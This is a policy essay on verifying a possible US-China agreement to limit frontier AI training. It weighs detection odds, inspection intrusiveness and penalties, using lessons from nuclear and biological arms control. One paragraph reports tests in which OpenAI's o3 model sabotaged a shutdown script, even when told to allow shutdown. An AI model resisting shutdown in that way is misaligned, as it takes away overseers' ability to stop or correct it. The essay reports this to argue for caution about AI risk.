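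The Harrises' objection holds for now against an agreement to stop frontier training altogether, because the technical layers are not yet ready. It is weaker against the running example, which lets both countries keep training. If China secretly trained a model under that agreement, the United States would have lost some time to testing, and perhaps some secrets to inspectors, but it would have kept training its own models.

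### Is a weak regime worse than none?

R Street bases its warning about false confidence on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began to build without restriction, after the other members had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street considers this the worse failure because the countries that complied had no warning.

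The two cases call for different precautions. Japan withdrew openly, so better inspections would not have helped the other naval powers, which needed to be ready to start building again. An AI agreement could prepare for an open withdrawal by letting each country keep the chips, staff and plans it would need to resume work quickly. The biological weapons case involved concealment under a convention that had no inspection system. That case is good evidence against signing a ban that nobody can check, but it does little to support R Street's advice to keep verifiable measures out of the talks.

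A weak verification regime can leave considerable doubt even when it finds nothing. Suppose American analysts put the chance that China is running a secret project at 40 per cent, and a regime would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing such a project within a year. In 100 situations like this, 40 would involve a secret project, and the regime would miss 20 of them. In the other 60, there would be nothing to find. After a year without a finding, the chance that a project exists would therefore be 20 in 80, or 25 per cent. That is still worrying, but the analysts would have better information than before.

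Now suppose officials wrongly believe the regime would expose nine projects in ten. They would expect it to miss only 4 of the 40, and after the same quiet year they would put the chance of a secret project at 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent. They might then cut spending on intelligence or drop their contingency plans for a breakdown of the agreement. The danger in this example comes from the officials' overestimate, because a regime with a 50 per cent chance of detection is useful to a government that knows the figure.

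However, nobody knows the true figure for an AI regime, and a government that has just signed a deal has political reasons to exaggerate it. This part of the false-confidence argument still holds, and it is a reason to have independent teams try to defeat the mechanisms before and after states adopt them, and to keep national intelligence at full strength throughout.

### The alternative is a race

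A government deciding whether to sign an imperfect agreement has to compare it with what would happen otherwise, rather than with an agreement that everybody obeys, which will always look better. Without an agreement, China would not need to hide a large training run. It could use its best chips and biggest data centres, and the United States would have no right to inspect them.

Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. The Quincy Institute, a US think tank that favours military restraint, noted in February 2026 that Russia stood accused of violating nine arms agreements or commitments, but still judged continued cooperation far better than having no agreements. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, expired that month. Both countries had kept to its numerical limits even after its verification measures were suspended. Perhaps neither much wanted to exceed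 those limits, which would make the treaty a weak test of compliance without verification.

Dodge and Hochberg do compare a treaty with a race, and they prefer the race because they think the United States can win it by controlling the supply of chips. But some of their evidence against treaties also counts against this plan. They cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. An export ban has to stop the same smuggling and remote access that a verifier would have to detect, and it has to do so without China's cooperation. If the United States can enforce its ban well enough to preserve its lead, tracking chips for an agreement cannot be hopeless.

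In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Wagman adds that this requires each to be confident enough in the other's restraint. How good verification must be then depends largely on what China wants. If China would rather hold back than race, and mainly fears holding back alone, moderately good verification may be enough. If it would prefer to cheat even if it were certain that the United States was complying, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, only a serious risk of being caught and punished would deter it.

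The comparison also depends on how dangerous the race itself is, so two people who agree about China and about inspections can still disagree about a deal. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a race carries a 10 per cent chance that China gains a decisive lead and a separate 10 per cent chance that haste causes a disaster that harms both countries. The total risk to the United States is 20 per cent. Under an agreement, suppose that China cheats half the time, escapes detection in three attempts out of ten, and gains a decisive lead whenever it escapes. That is a 15 per cent risk, and a 2 per cent risk of disaster brings the total to 17. The agreement is slightly safer, although it makes a Chinese lead more likely. But if haste in a race adds only 2 per cent, the race carries a 12 per cent risk and the agreement at least 15.

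Dodge and Hochberg seem to take the danger of losing control seriously. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such capabilities is extremely important. Yet they recommend going as quickly as possible, without weighing how that speed might add to the danger.

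Some analysts would avoid the choice for now. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) expresses doubt that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible at present and suggests that the two countries improve AI safety in parallel. The Korea Times column similarly proposes that each country see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from driving a reckless acceleration. Both approaches could begin without near-certain verification, though neither would stop a government that had decided to race.

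A government that waits for more certainty can also lose the agreement it wanted. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on how many inspections a year each side could make on the other's territory. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground testing legal.

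The Harrises urge Washington to prepare enforcement tools now rather than wait idly, because they expect the push for an agreement to come suddenly, after a disaster. If they are right about the timing, Trump and Xi would have to rely on whatever verification technology already existed.

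## The case that inspection reveals too much

A government that wants to check a rival more thoroughly usually needs closer access to the rival's buildings, staff and records, and it can use that access to spy. Some scholars think this risk of spying, more than the fear of cheating, explains why rival states so rarely limit their weapons. If they are right, verification can be too thorough as well as too weak, because even a state that intends to comply may refuse the inspections.

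### Why rivals rarely agree to limits

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that two rivals would both save money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce. Each may fear that the other will cheat, but a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse such inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

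Their model has two states, a prover and a verifier. The prover can build up its arms in secret, and the verifier can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an attack, all of which are costly. A deal lets both avoid these costs. The prover promises not to arm and may open itself to monitoring, and in return the verifier offers it a better settlement of their disputes. If the verifier detects cheating, the deal collapses.

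The deal can last only if cheating does not pay. With the symbols slightly simplified, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the verifier detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k. G is how much better off the prover would be with the new weapons than if the verifier caught and punished it. S is the amount the deal saves the two states together, and the most the verifier can offer as a reward for compliance. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1, so future gains count a little less than present ones. The left side of the inequality is the reward the prover can expect to lose, either because the verifier detects the programme or because the programme succeeds and becomes obvious, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

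Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme costs 1 unit, has a 10 per cent chance of success and would be worth 60 units, while the deal saves 10. Leaving out δ, the temptation is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5 units. The reward of 10 outweighs it only if cheating comes to light at least half the time. This means 0.1 + 0.9τ must reach 0.5, so τ must be at least 44 per cent. If satellites and spies can achieve that, the states can make a deal without inspections. If they achieve only 30 per cent, the prover has to allow inspections.

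The second condition sets a ceiling on access. As access grows, the verifier learns more about the prover's weaknesses and would do better in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, it would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal, and a prover that foresees this will refuse that much access. If the ceiling in the example is a 60 per cent chance of detection, any scheme between 44 and 60 per cent can support a deal. If it is 40 per cent, no scheme can, even though both states would prefer a deal to a race.

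Coe and Vaynman also prove that, in their model, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal without perfect monitoring, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreement fails in the model because inspection that detects cheating better also reveals more about the inspected state. But the proof assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which may not hold for AI, and it leaves out false alarms.

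The model has only one prover. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend it to two states that can both arm, as in the running example, and the main results still hold.

### When states let inspectors in

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and guarding Saddam. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as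 evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This case is a reason to be cautious about a suggested rule for an AI agreement, that refusing an inspection should itself count as a breach. A state that is complying with the agreement may still refuse an inspection because it has other secrets to keep from the inspectors.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, the United States asked for intrusive inspections at only one production site. It also devised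 a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement, but they judged the remaining checks good enough.

These cases are strong evidence that governments take the trade-off seriously, but weaker evidence that it usually decides the outcome, because other things changed too. For example, the Soviet Union had a new leader by the second round of INF talks. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

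### Missile silos and fermenters

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and when it is low, a verifier needs more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and when it is high, the same access exposes more information.

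Limits on long-range missiles became much easier to verify during the 1960s. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on these missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the end of the decade, missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Analysts could now tell them apart in satellite images, and Washington stopped demanding inspections for the missile limits it negotiated in the 1970s.

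Biotechnology is at the other extreme. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system, although governments also quarrelled over export controls and biodefence research.

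| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: almost no working limits |

A deal can be possible even when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as they are with nuclear material. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely. But nuclear plants are usually separate from the host country's other facilities, so inspecting them closely reveals little about its tanks or other industries.

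Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong with biotechnology and cyber weapons, and they call the challenges to controlling it "insurmountable". This is an extrapolation, since AI is not among their 24 cases. They are also discussing limits on military AI, which an inspector might recognise only from the inner workings of the software. A rule about large training runs is narrower, and War on the Rocks places the chips used for such runs somewhere between silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to recognise as a physical installation, but it may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once.

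Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use such technologies rather than which ones they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. This approach would be of little use to a government that fears a rival could gain a decisive lead from one secret project.

### What the records would disclose

War on the Rocks analyses an agreement almost the same as the running example. To check a declared run, a verifier might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what work they are doing. The verifier could learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

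Even a record of compliance can be revealing. Suppose a laboratory receives a certificate for each large training run, stating only that the run obeyed the rules. After two years, a rival would know how often the laboratory starts a new run. If the certificates stopped while power use stayed high and the laboratory advertised for sales staff, the rival might guess that a new product was close. Outages at declared sites would also show how reliable the country's computing is.

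Better analysis makes it easier to detect violations, but also to learn about permitted activity. Software that can pick out a forbidden training run in noisy power readings can also pick out the schedule of permitted ones. The prover also has to consider future software, because a verifier that keeps the readings can analyse them again with better systems in five years. This is one reason Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) concludes that using AI for monitoring would on balance make arms control agreements less likely. AI would speed up the analysis, but the monitored state could not know what its rival's secret algorithms could extract.

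Vaynman's paper calls the missing quality "demonstrable control". A host can decide where a human inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around and remembering what they saw, even if it confiscates their notes. A fixed camera offers more control because the two sides can agree on its direction and resolution. The monitored state must also be able to confirm that the device works as promised, so old, familiar equipment can be better than an advanced sensor whose owner will not explain it.

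War on the Rocks sets a requirement for the whole verification regime, which it calls filterability. The regime itself should separate evidence of compliance from secrets, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on.

### What each added mechanism costs

The earlier example of six independent mechanisms, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, left out the risk of exposing secrets. Suppose each mechanism also has a 5 per cent chance a year of giving away a serious secret. The first mechanism adds 30 percentage points to the chance of detection and 5 to the chance of exposure. The sixth adds only 5 points to the chance of detection but still adds about 4 to the chance of exposure, and all six together have a 26 per cent chance a year of giving away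 a secret. A government that would accept three mechanisms could therefore reasonably refuse six.

The exposure could be higher than this if a verifier combines harmless-looking data from several mechanisms, or lower if two mechanisms reveal the same thing. So the choice of mechanisms matters as much as their number. Satellites and spies add little to the exposure from a deal, since rivals use them with or without one, and they can reduce how much inspections reveal. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that once commercial satellite images show where a base is, naming it as an inspection site gives away no secret location.

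Demonstrable control also conflicts with the earlier suggestion that the parties keep some mechanisms confidential. Secrecy could work for national intelligence, but a government is unlikely to let a foreign rival attach a device to its servers without knowing exactly what the device records.

### Checking a run without seeing it

The INF sensor revealed only one fact about a missile. Researchers working on nuclear warhead verification have tried to do the same with information barriers, which remove sensitive details from a measurement, and with proofs that show two objects match without revealing what either looks like. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative set out a scheme for AI that would reduce inspection of declared computing largely to an exchange of test results.

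It draws on Confidential Computing, a family of chip features that let two parties run an agreed program on their private data and both learn the result without seeing each other's data. The chip keeps the data in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and it issues a signed statement of which program ran there.

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model above the threshold and has to show that the model passed the biology test. During training, hardware in the developer's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the code, the data and the model's weights. The strings do not reveal this material, but if the developer later presents different material, the strings will not match it. The American verifier receives only the strings.

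The developer then encrypts the material and sends it to a neutral data centre that the two governments have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the strings and check the training run against the rules. The United States can add test questions that China does not see. Neither government can read the other's data, and both receive the verdict, which could be a simple pass or fail.

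The scheme also needs physical security, because anyone who can open a machine may be able to tamper with it. Both sides would inspect the hardware at the developer's site and the neutral one, then monitor it continuously. In effect, the neutral data centre would do the job of a trusted outside inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman say that such an inspector could in principle eliminate the trade-off if both states trusted it and neither could penetrate it, conditions that the inspectors in Iraq did not meet.

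Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the Confidential Computing features of the AI chips themselves. But advanced chips are too complex for anyone to check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia's chips and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. The other way puts narrow-purpose devices in the network equipment around the chips, where they would produce commitments to all the traffic. These devices can be much simpler, so the two sides could make them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work could perhaps be enough to design, build and install them, but they say the difficulty and cost of using this method at scale are unknown.

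The two versions could run side by side, so that a state would have to defeat two independent pieces of hardware. This kind of layering would reveal less than most, because the verifier would still receive little more than a verdict.

### What still has to withstand a state

Even a pass-or-fail result reveals some information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities, so a verifier that could set unlimited secret tests might use them to work out how a rival's model was made. But if the developer could read the tests first, it could train the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest further checks to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, but accept that these checks may never be perfect. Limiting the number of tests would also reduce how much the verifier could learn.

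Some parts of the scheme already exist. Some leading AI chips support Confidential Computing, so governments could begin with those, and networking and cryptographic commitments are mature technologies. Harack and colleagues list basic problems that still need research, including how well Confidential Computing resists extremely sophisticated attacks, how to inspect data centre hardware, and how to build a neutral data centre that keeps its contents safe from everyone.

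The Oxford Martin forecast of workable checks within a few years depends on defences holding against an unusually strong attacker. A company renting cloud servers may use Confidential Computing to protect its data from the cloud provider. In an AI agreement, the potential attacker would be a government that has the machines on its own territory and could practise attacking identical ones for years. War on the Rocks calls it "conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier compute can provide the information needed for verification without exposing secrets to such an adversary.

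Undeclared sites would still need other checks. If a satellite detected unexplained heat at a military base, inspectors would have to visit, and the base might hold secrets far more sensitive than a company's training code. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by giving inspectors broad access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that inspecting the bases could have given the United States a list of targets. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would leave national intelligence agencies to watch some of the likeliest places for a state to hide a data centre.

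## How high must the chance of detection be?

A secret project is more likely to go unnoticed if some military bases are monitored only by spies and satellites. How much that matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating and what it would lose if others found out. A state with little to gain and much to lose may comply even if inspectors would probably miss a violation. One that expects a secret project to put it permanently ahead may risk cheating even when the inspectors are very good.

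### A simple condition for deterrence

Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody discovers in time, and L what it loses if somebody does. Both are differences from what the state would get by complying. If p is the chance of discovery, a state that cheats can expect (1 − p)G − pL, and a state that complies gets zero on this scale. Cheating therefore does not pay when pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which is the same as

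p > G / (G + L)

Only the ratio of gain to loss matters. If the loss is four times the gain, any detection probability above 20 per cent makes cheating a bad bet. If the two are equal, the verifier needs more than 50 per cent. If the gain is ten times the loss, it needs about 91 per cent. (Coe and Vaynman's condition works in a similar way. The reward that their prover forfeits by cheating is part of L here, along with any punishment.)

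The same formula gives the largest temptation that a regime can deter.

| Detection probability | Largest gain it deters, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 66% | 1.9 |
| 88% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 66 and 88 per cent rows match the earlier examples of three and six independent mechanisms that each work 30 per cent of the time. Three such mechanisms would deter a government that would gain almost twice as much from success as it would lose from failure.

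A regime needs near-certain detection only if the gain from a violation far exceeds any loss that other states could impose, or if they would discover the violation too late to undo it. The Harrises' position fits such a case. If one secret project could give its owner permanent dominance, the gain might be a hundred times the loss, and a 95 per cent chance of detection would not be enough. If the project would only give its owner a few months' lead, which rivals could close, a much weaker regime would be enough. People who agree about inspections may therefore still disagree about whether 60 per cent is acceptable, because they differ on how much a secret AI model would be worth.

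### What the calculation leaves out

Neither the United States nor China knows what values the other would put into this formula. Suppose American analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that China's gain from cheating undetected would equal its loss from being caught, and a 20 per cent chance that the gain would be ten times the loss. A regime with a 70 per cent chance of detection deters China in the first case but not in the second. The chance of an attempt is then 20 per cent, and the chance of an attempt that escapes detection is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Raising the chance of detection to 92 per cent would deter China in both cases. Whether that is worth the extra intrusion depends on how much an undetected project would harm the United States, which the formula does not include because it covers only the cheat's gains and losses.

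The condition also assumes a leader who weighs gains and losses evenly. Some leaders like risky bets, and others may believe that they are about to lose the race, or power at home, and so have little left to lose. Deterrence also depends on how likely the leader thinks detection is, and the officials running a secret project have strong reasons to assure their superiors that nobody will find it.

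Doubt about whether violations will be punished weakens deterrence most. Suppose other governments act on only half of the violations they discover, and the cheating state keeps its gain whenever they do nothing. Half of p must then exceed G/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the required detection probability rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If the two are equal, even certain detection only reduces the expected gain from cheating to zero. Fear of unjust punishment also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects penalties whatever it does loses less by cheating.

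### Detection has to come before breakout

Breakout time is the time a cheating state needs to turn a violation into an advantage that others cannot undo. A discovery after that point may be accurate but does not help, so p should count only the discoveries that leave time to act. The requirement is

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Responding takes time because governments have to confirm a finding, agree on what to do, and wait for their measures to have an effect.

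If a secret training run lasts six months and its owner then needs three months to turn the model into a lasting advantage, breakout time is nine months. If other governments need four months to respond, they must detect the run within the first five. At the 20 per cent monthly chance of detection used earlier, they have about a 67 per cent chance of doing so. If they need seven months to respond, they must detect it within the first two, and the chance falls to 36 per cent. To get back to 67 per cent through better detection alone, they would have to raise the monthly chance from 20 to about 43 per cent, which may be harder than preparing a faster response.

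Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, made the same kind of comparison in April 1979. The United States had just lost two listening posts in Iran that helped it monitor Soviet missile tests, and it was about to sign SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported that Brown expected it to take about a year to regain the ability to verify the treaty adequately. He suggested that this gap would not be decisive, because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete a programme that violated the treaty.

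Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University put rough numbers on this argument in a paper for a mock Senate hearing, published in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). A new weapon had to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, which took about ten years. American sensors had some chance of detecting every stage except research. Even if that chance were only 50 per cent at each stage, the Soviet Union would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing all four undetected. This calculation, like the earlier formula for combining mechanisms, treats the chances as independent.

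A six-month training run gives the verifier a twentieth of that time. But a state also has to collect chips, prepare a building and connect the power before it can start training. If the agreement covers only training runs, these steps are allowed, and breakout time starts on the first day of training. If hiding a large stock of chips is itself a violation, the verifier can act months or years earlier. Negotiators can therefore lengthen breakout time, to some extent, by prohibiting the steps that come before training.

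### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials have never required certainty in verifying a nuclear treaty. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested an absolute capability that nobody could attain. They spoke of "adequacy" instead, and rated it from very low to high confidence. Milburn and Watman put the deterrence condition into words when they defined adequate verification as the level that makes timely discovery likely enough "to deter a significant violation".

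President Carter's administration applied the standard to SALT II. A White House statement concluded that the treaty was "adequately verifiable" and cited the Senate intelligence committee's findings as support. The committee had also found that, without the treaty, the Soviet Union would be free to conceal and deceive more widely, which could make its forces even harder to monitor.

The Reagan administration preferred the term "effective verification". Paul Nitze, who had led the US delegation when the INF talks opened in 1981, explained it to the National Press Club in December 1987, in an address filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). The United States had to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, and able to detect such a violation "in time to respond as necessary".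 Nitze added that this ability to detect and respond would itself deter violations. Like the earlier standard, effective verification allowed for small violations that nobody would find, although the new term may have sounded stricter.

Nitze answered no to the rhetorical question of whether the INF Treaty guaranteed that the Soviet Union could not hide a missile. Only unrestricted inspections, which Washington had already decided against, would offer hope of such a guarantee. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the following month that no verification regime could provide such assurance.

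Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, said that classified estimates allowed for up to 300 Soviet missiles beyond the 650 that Moscow had declared. If so, the Soviet Union would have hidden almost a third of its force before inspections began. Nitze replied that intelligence estimates varied and that the declared figures were broadly within their range. He also argued that hidden missiles would lose much of their value and become less reliable every year, because the Soviet Union could not test them in flight, train crews or maintain their bases without being noticed.

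The inspectors stationed at missile plants served a similar purpose. They watched what came out of the plant where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, because that was the easiest place to assemble more. A secret plant elsewhere was still possible, but it would have cost more and taken longer to build.

Nitze's standard applies to an AI agreement better than his reassurance about hidden missiles does. A developer can test a model in the building where it was trained, copy it in hours and use it for further research, without anything like a missile flight test that satellites could see. The model would become outdated as rivals improved theirs, but it might be useful before then. Verifiers of an AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on what they could detect before and during training.

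Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a significant violation. In the running example, a secret run slightly above the threshold might change little, but one ten times larger than any declared run could matter a lot. Small violations can also add up. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that a series of incremental breaches could alter the military balance.

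### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The IAEA defines "significant" and "timely" numerically. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. Detection time is the longest period that may pass between the diversion of a given amount and its detection. The agency sets shorter detection-time goals for material closer to weapons use, such as separated plutonium.

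*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, gives the amounts as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, inspectors measure enough randomly chosen containers to have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. They accept the remaining risk because each further measurement raises the chance of detection by less than the one before.

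Critics think the amounts are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a moderately skilled weapons programme could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, from 3.5 kilograms of plutonium. If that is right, a state could divert enough for two such bombs while staying below one significant quantity. A compute threshold set too high would carry the same risk.

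The 90 to 95 per cent goal also applies only to material that states have declared. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted its strongest inspection rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. Most of those states are probably hiding nothing, but governments have lived for years with the kind of doubt about secret sites that sceptics of an AI agreement find unacceptable. They could accept this doubt partly because a secret bomb programme usually takes years.

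### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 test ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the number of on-site inspections, as well as about procedures and treaty language. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government could tolerate. As War on the Rocks points out, no technical expert had calculated either one.

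An invented example shows how much the number of visits mattered. Suppose that 25 suspicious tremors occur in a year and that five are secret tests. Inspectors choose tremors at random, and a visit always reveals a test. Three visits would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have an 84 per cent chance. By the deterrence condition, three visits would deter a government whose gain was no greater than its loss, and seven would deter one whose gain was up to about five times its loss. If only one tremor were a secret test, the chance of exposing it would be 12 per cent with three visits and 28 per cent with seven.

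The two sides were arguing over a real difference, but even three inspections would have made a long series of secret tests risky. When the talks failed, the United States kept its right to test underground, which may have made the outcome easier to accept.

Technology later removed much of the original uncertainty. Baker reports that an international network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. This supports continued research on AI verification, although a hidden data centre doesn't produce a seismic signal as a nuclear test does.

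### What the failed regimes could not see

The two worst failures happened in places that the verification regimes had left uncovered.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so verification covered almost nothing. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Other governments had to rely on their own intelligence, and Soviet leaders had little reason to fear a penalty even if that intelligence exposed a violation. Because both the chance of detection and the likely penalty were too low, the case doesn't show how a state would behave under a partial regime with real inspections and credible penalties.

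Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. The inspection agreements focused on declared sites and gave the agency little power to look elsewhere. According to Baker, the programme was discovered only because the US-led coalition won the Gulf War, by which time Iraq had nearly developed a weapon.

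Baker lists several explanations experts have offered for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them. They thought that most states would be unable to produce weapons material on their own, and that far-reaching inspections would be politically unacceptable. They also knew of no good method for finding hidden sites.

Iraq's choice fits a wider pattern. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility covered by these inspections. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead. This is evidence that a high chance of detection deters violations, but it may only move them somewhere else, as the weakest-link rule predicts.

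After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as collecting environmental samples. It also negotiated additional protocols, which let inspectors visit many more locations at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run secret facilities for producing nuclear material while it had an additional protocol in force. He cautions that this record is short and nearly untested. But these powers let inspectors take samples at three suspected sites in Iran, where they found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

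The INF Treaty's record is better. Neither side accused the other of a serious secret violation until 2014, when the United States said Russia had developed and flight-tested a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially by satellites and other national means, was adequate. But detection did not make Russia give up the missile, and the United States eventually left the treaty.

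All these records omit violations that nobody discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few in the nuclear case, since states that build a bomb usually want others to know about it. A secret AI model might be most useful for finding software flaws or speeding up research, and its owner could have good reason to stay quiet. A clean record would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance with an AI agreement than with a nuclear one.

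### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger verification?

If governments followed the deterrence condition, they would demand the strictest checks where cheating would bring the greatest gain. *Trust but Quantify*, a study by Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University, tested a related idea by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, provisions for satellites and similar national means of monitoring, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover.

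| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, though there were large exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand strict checks of each other and similar abilities to carry them out, while agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. This pattern is mildly encouraging for the two-party running example.

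The scores describe what an agreement provides for, so START I's 58.69 is not a 59 per cent chance of detection. They also depend on the researchers' chosen weights, which are highest for the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. A low score can be harmless if governments would gain little by cheating. Few would gain much by putting weapons in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union evidently saw a large gain in biological weapons.

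Wan and colleagues expect AI governance to rely on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to systems and training data would be harder to achieve and to justify. This is plausible as a political forecast, but if a secret model could bring a very large gain, these lighter checks would deter violations only if the penalties were severe.

### What penalties could make cheating too costly?

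Better detection is of little use if nobody responds to what it finds. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, by a critic of SALT II, argued that the treaty had more serious problems than collecting information. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States had found the radar and then argued about what to do. The foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that the new treaty also lacked penalties and urged the Senate to add them if the president would not.

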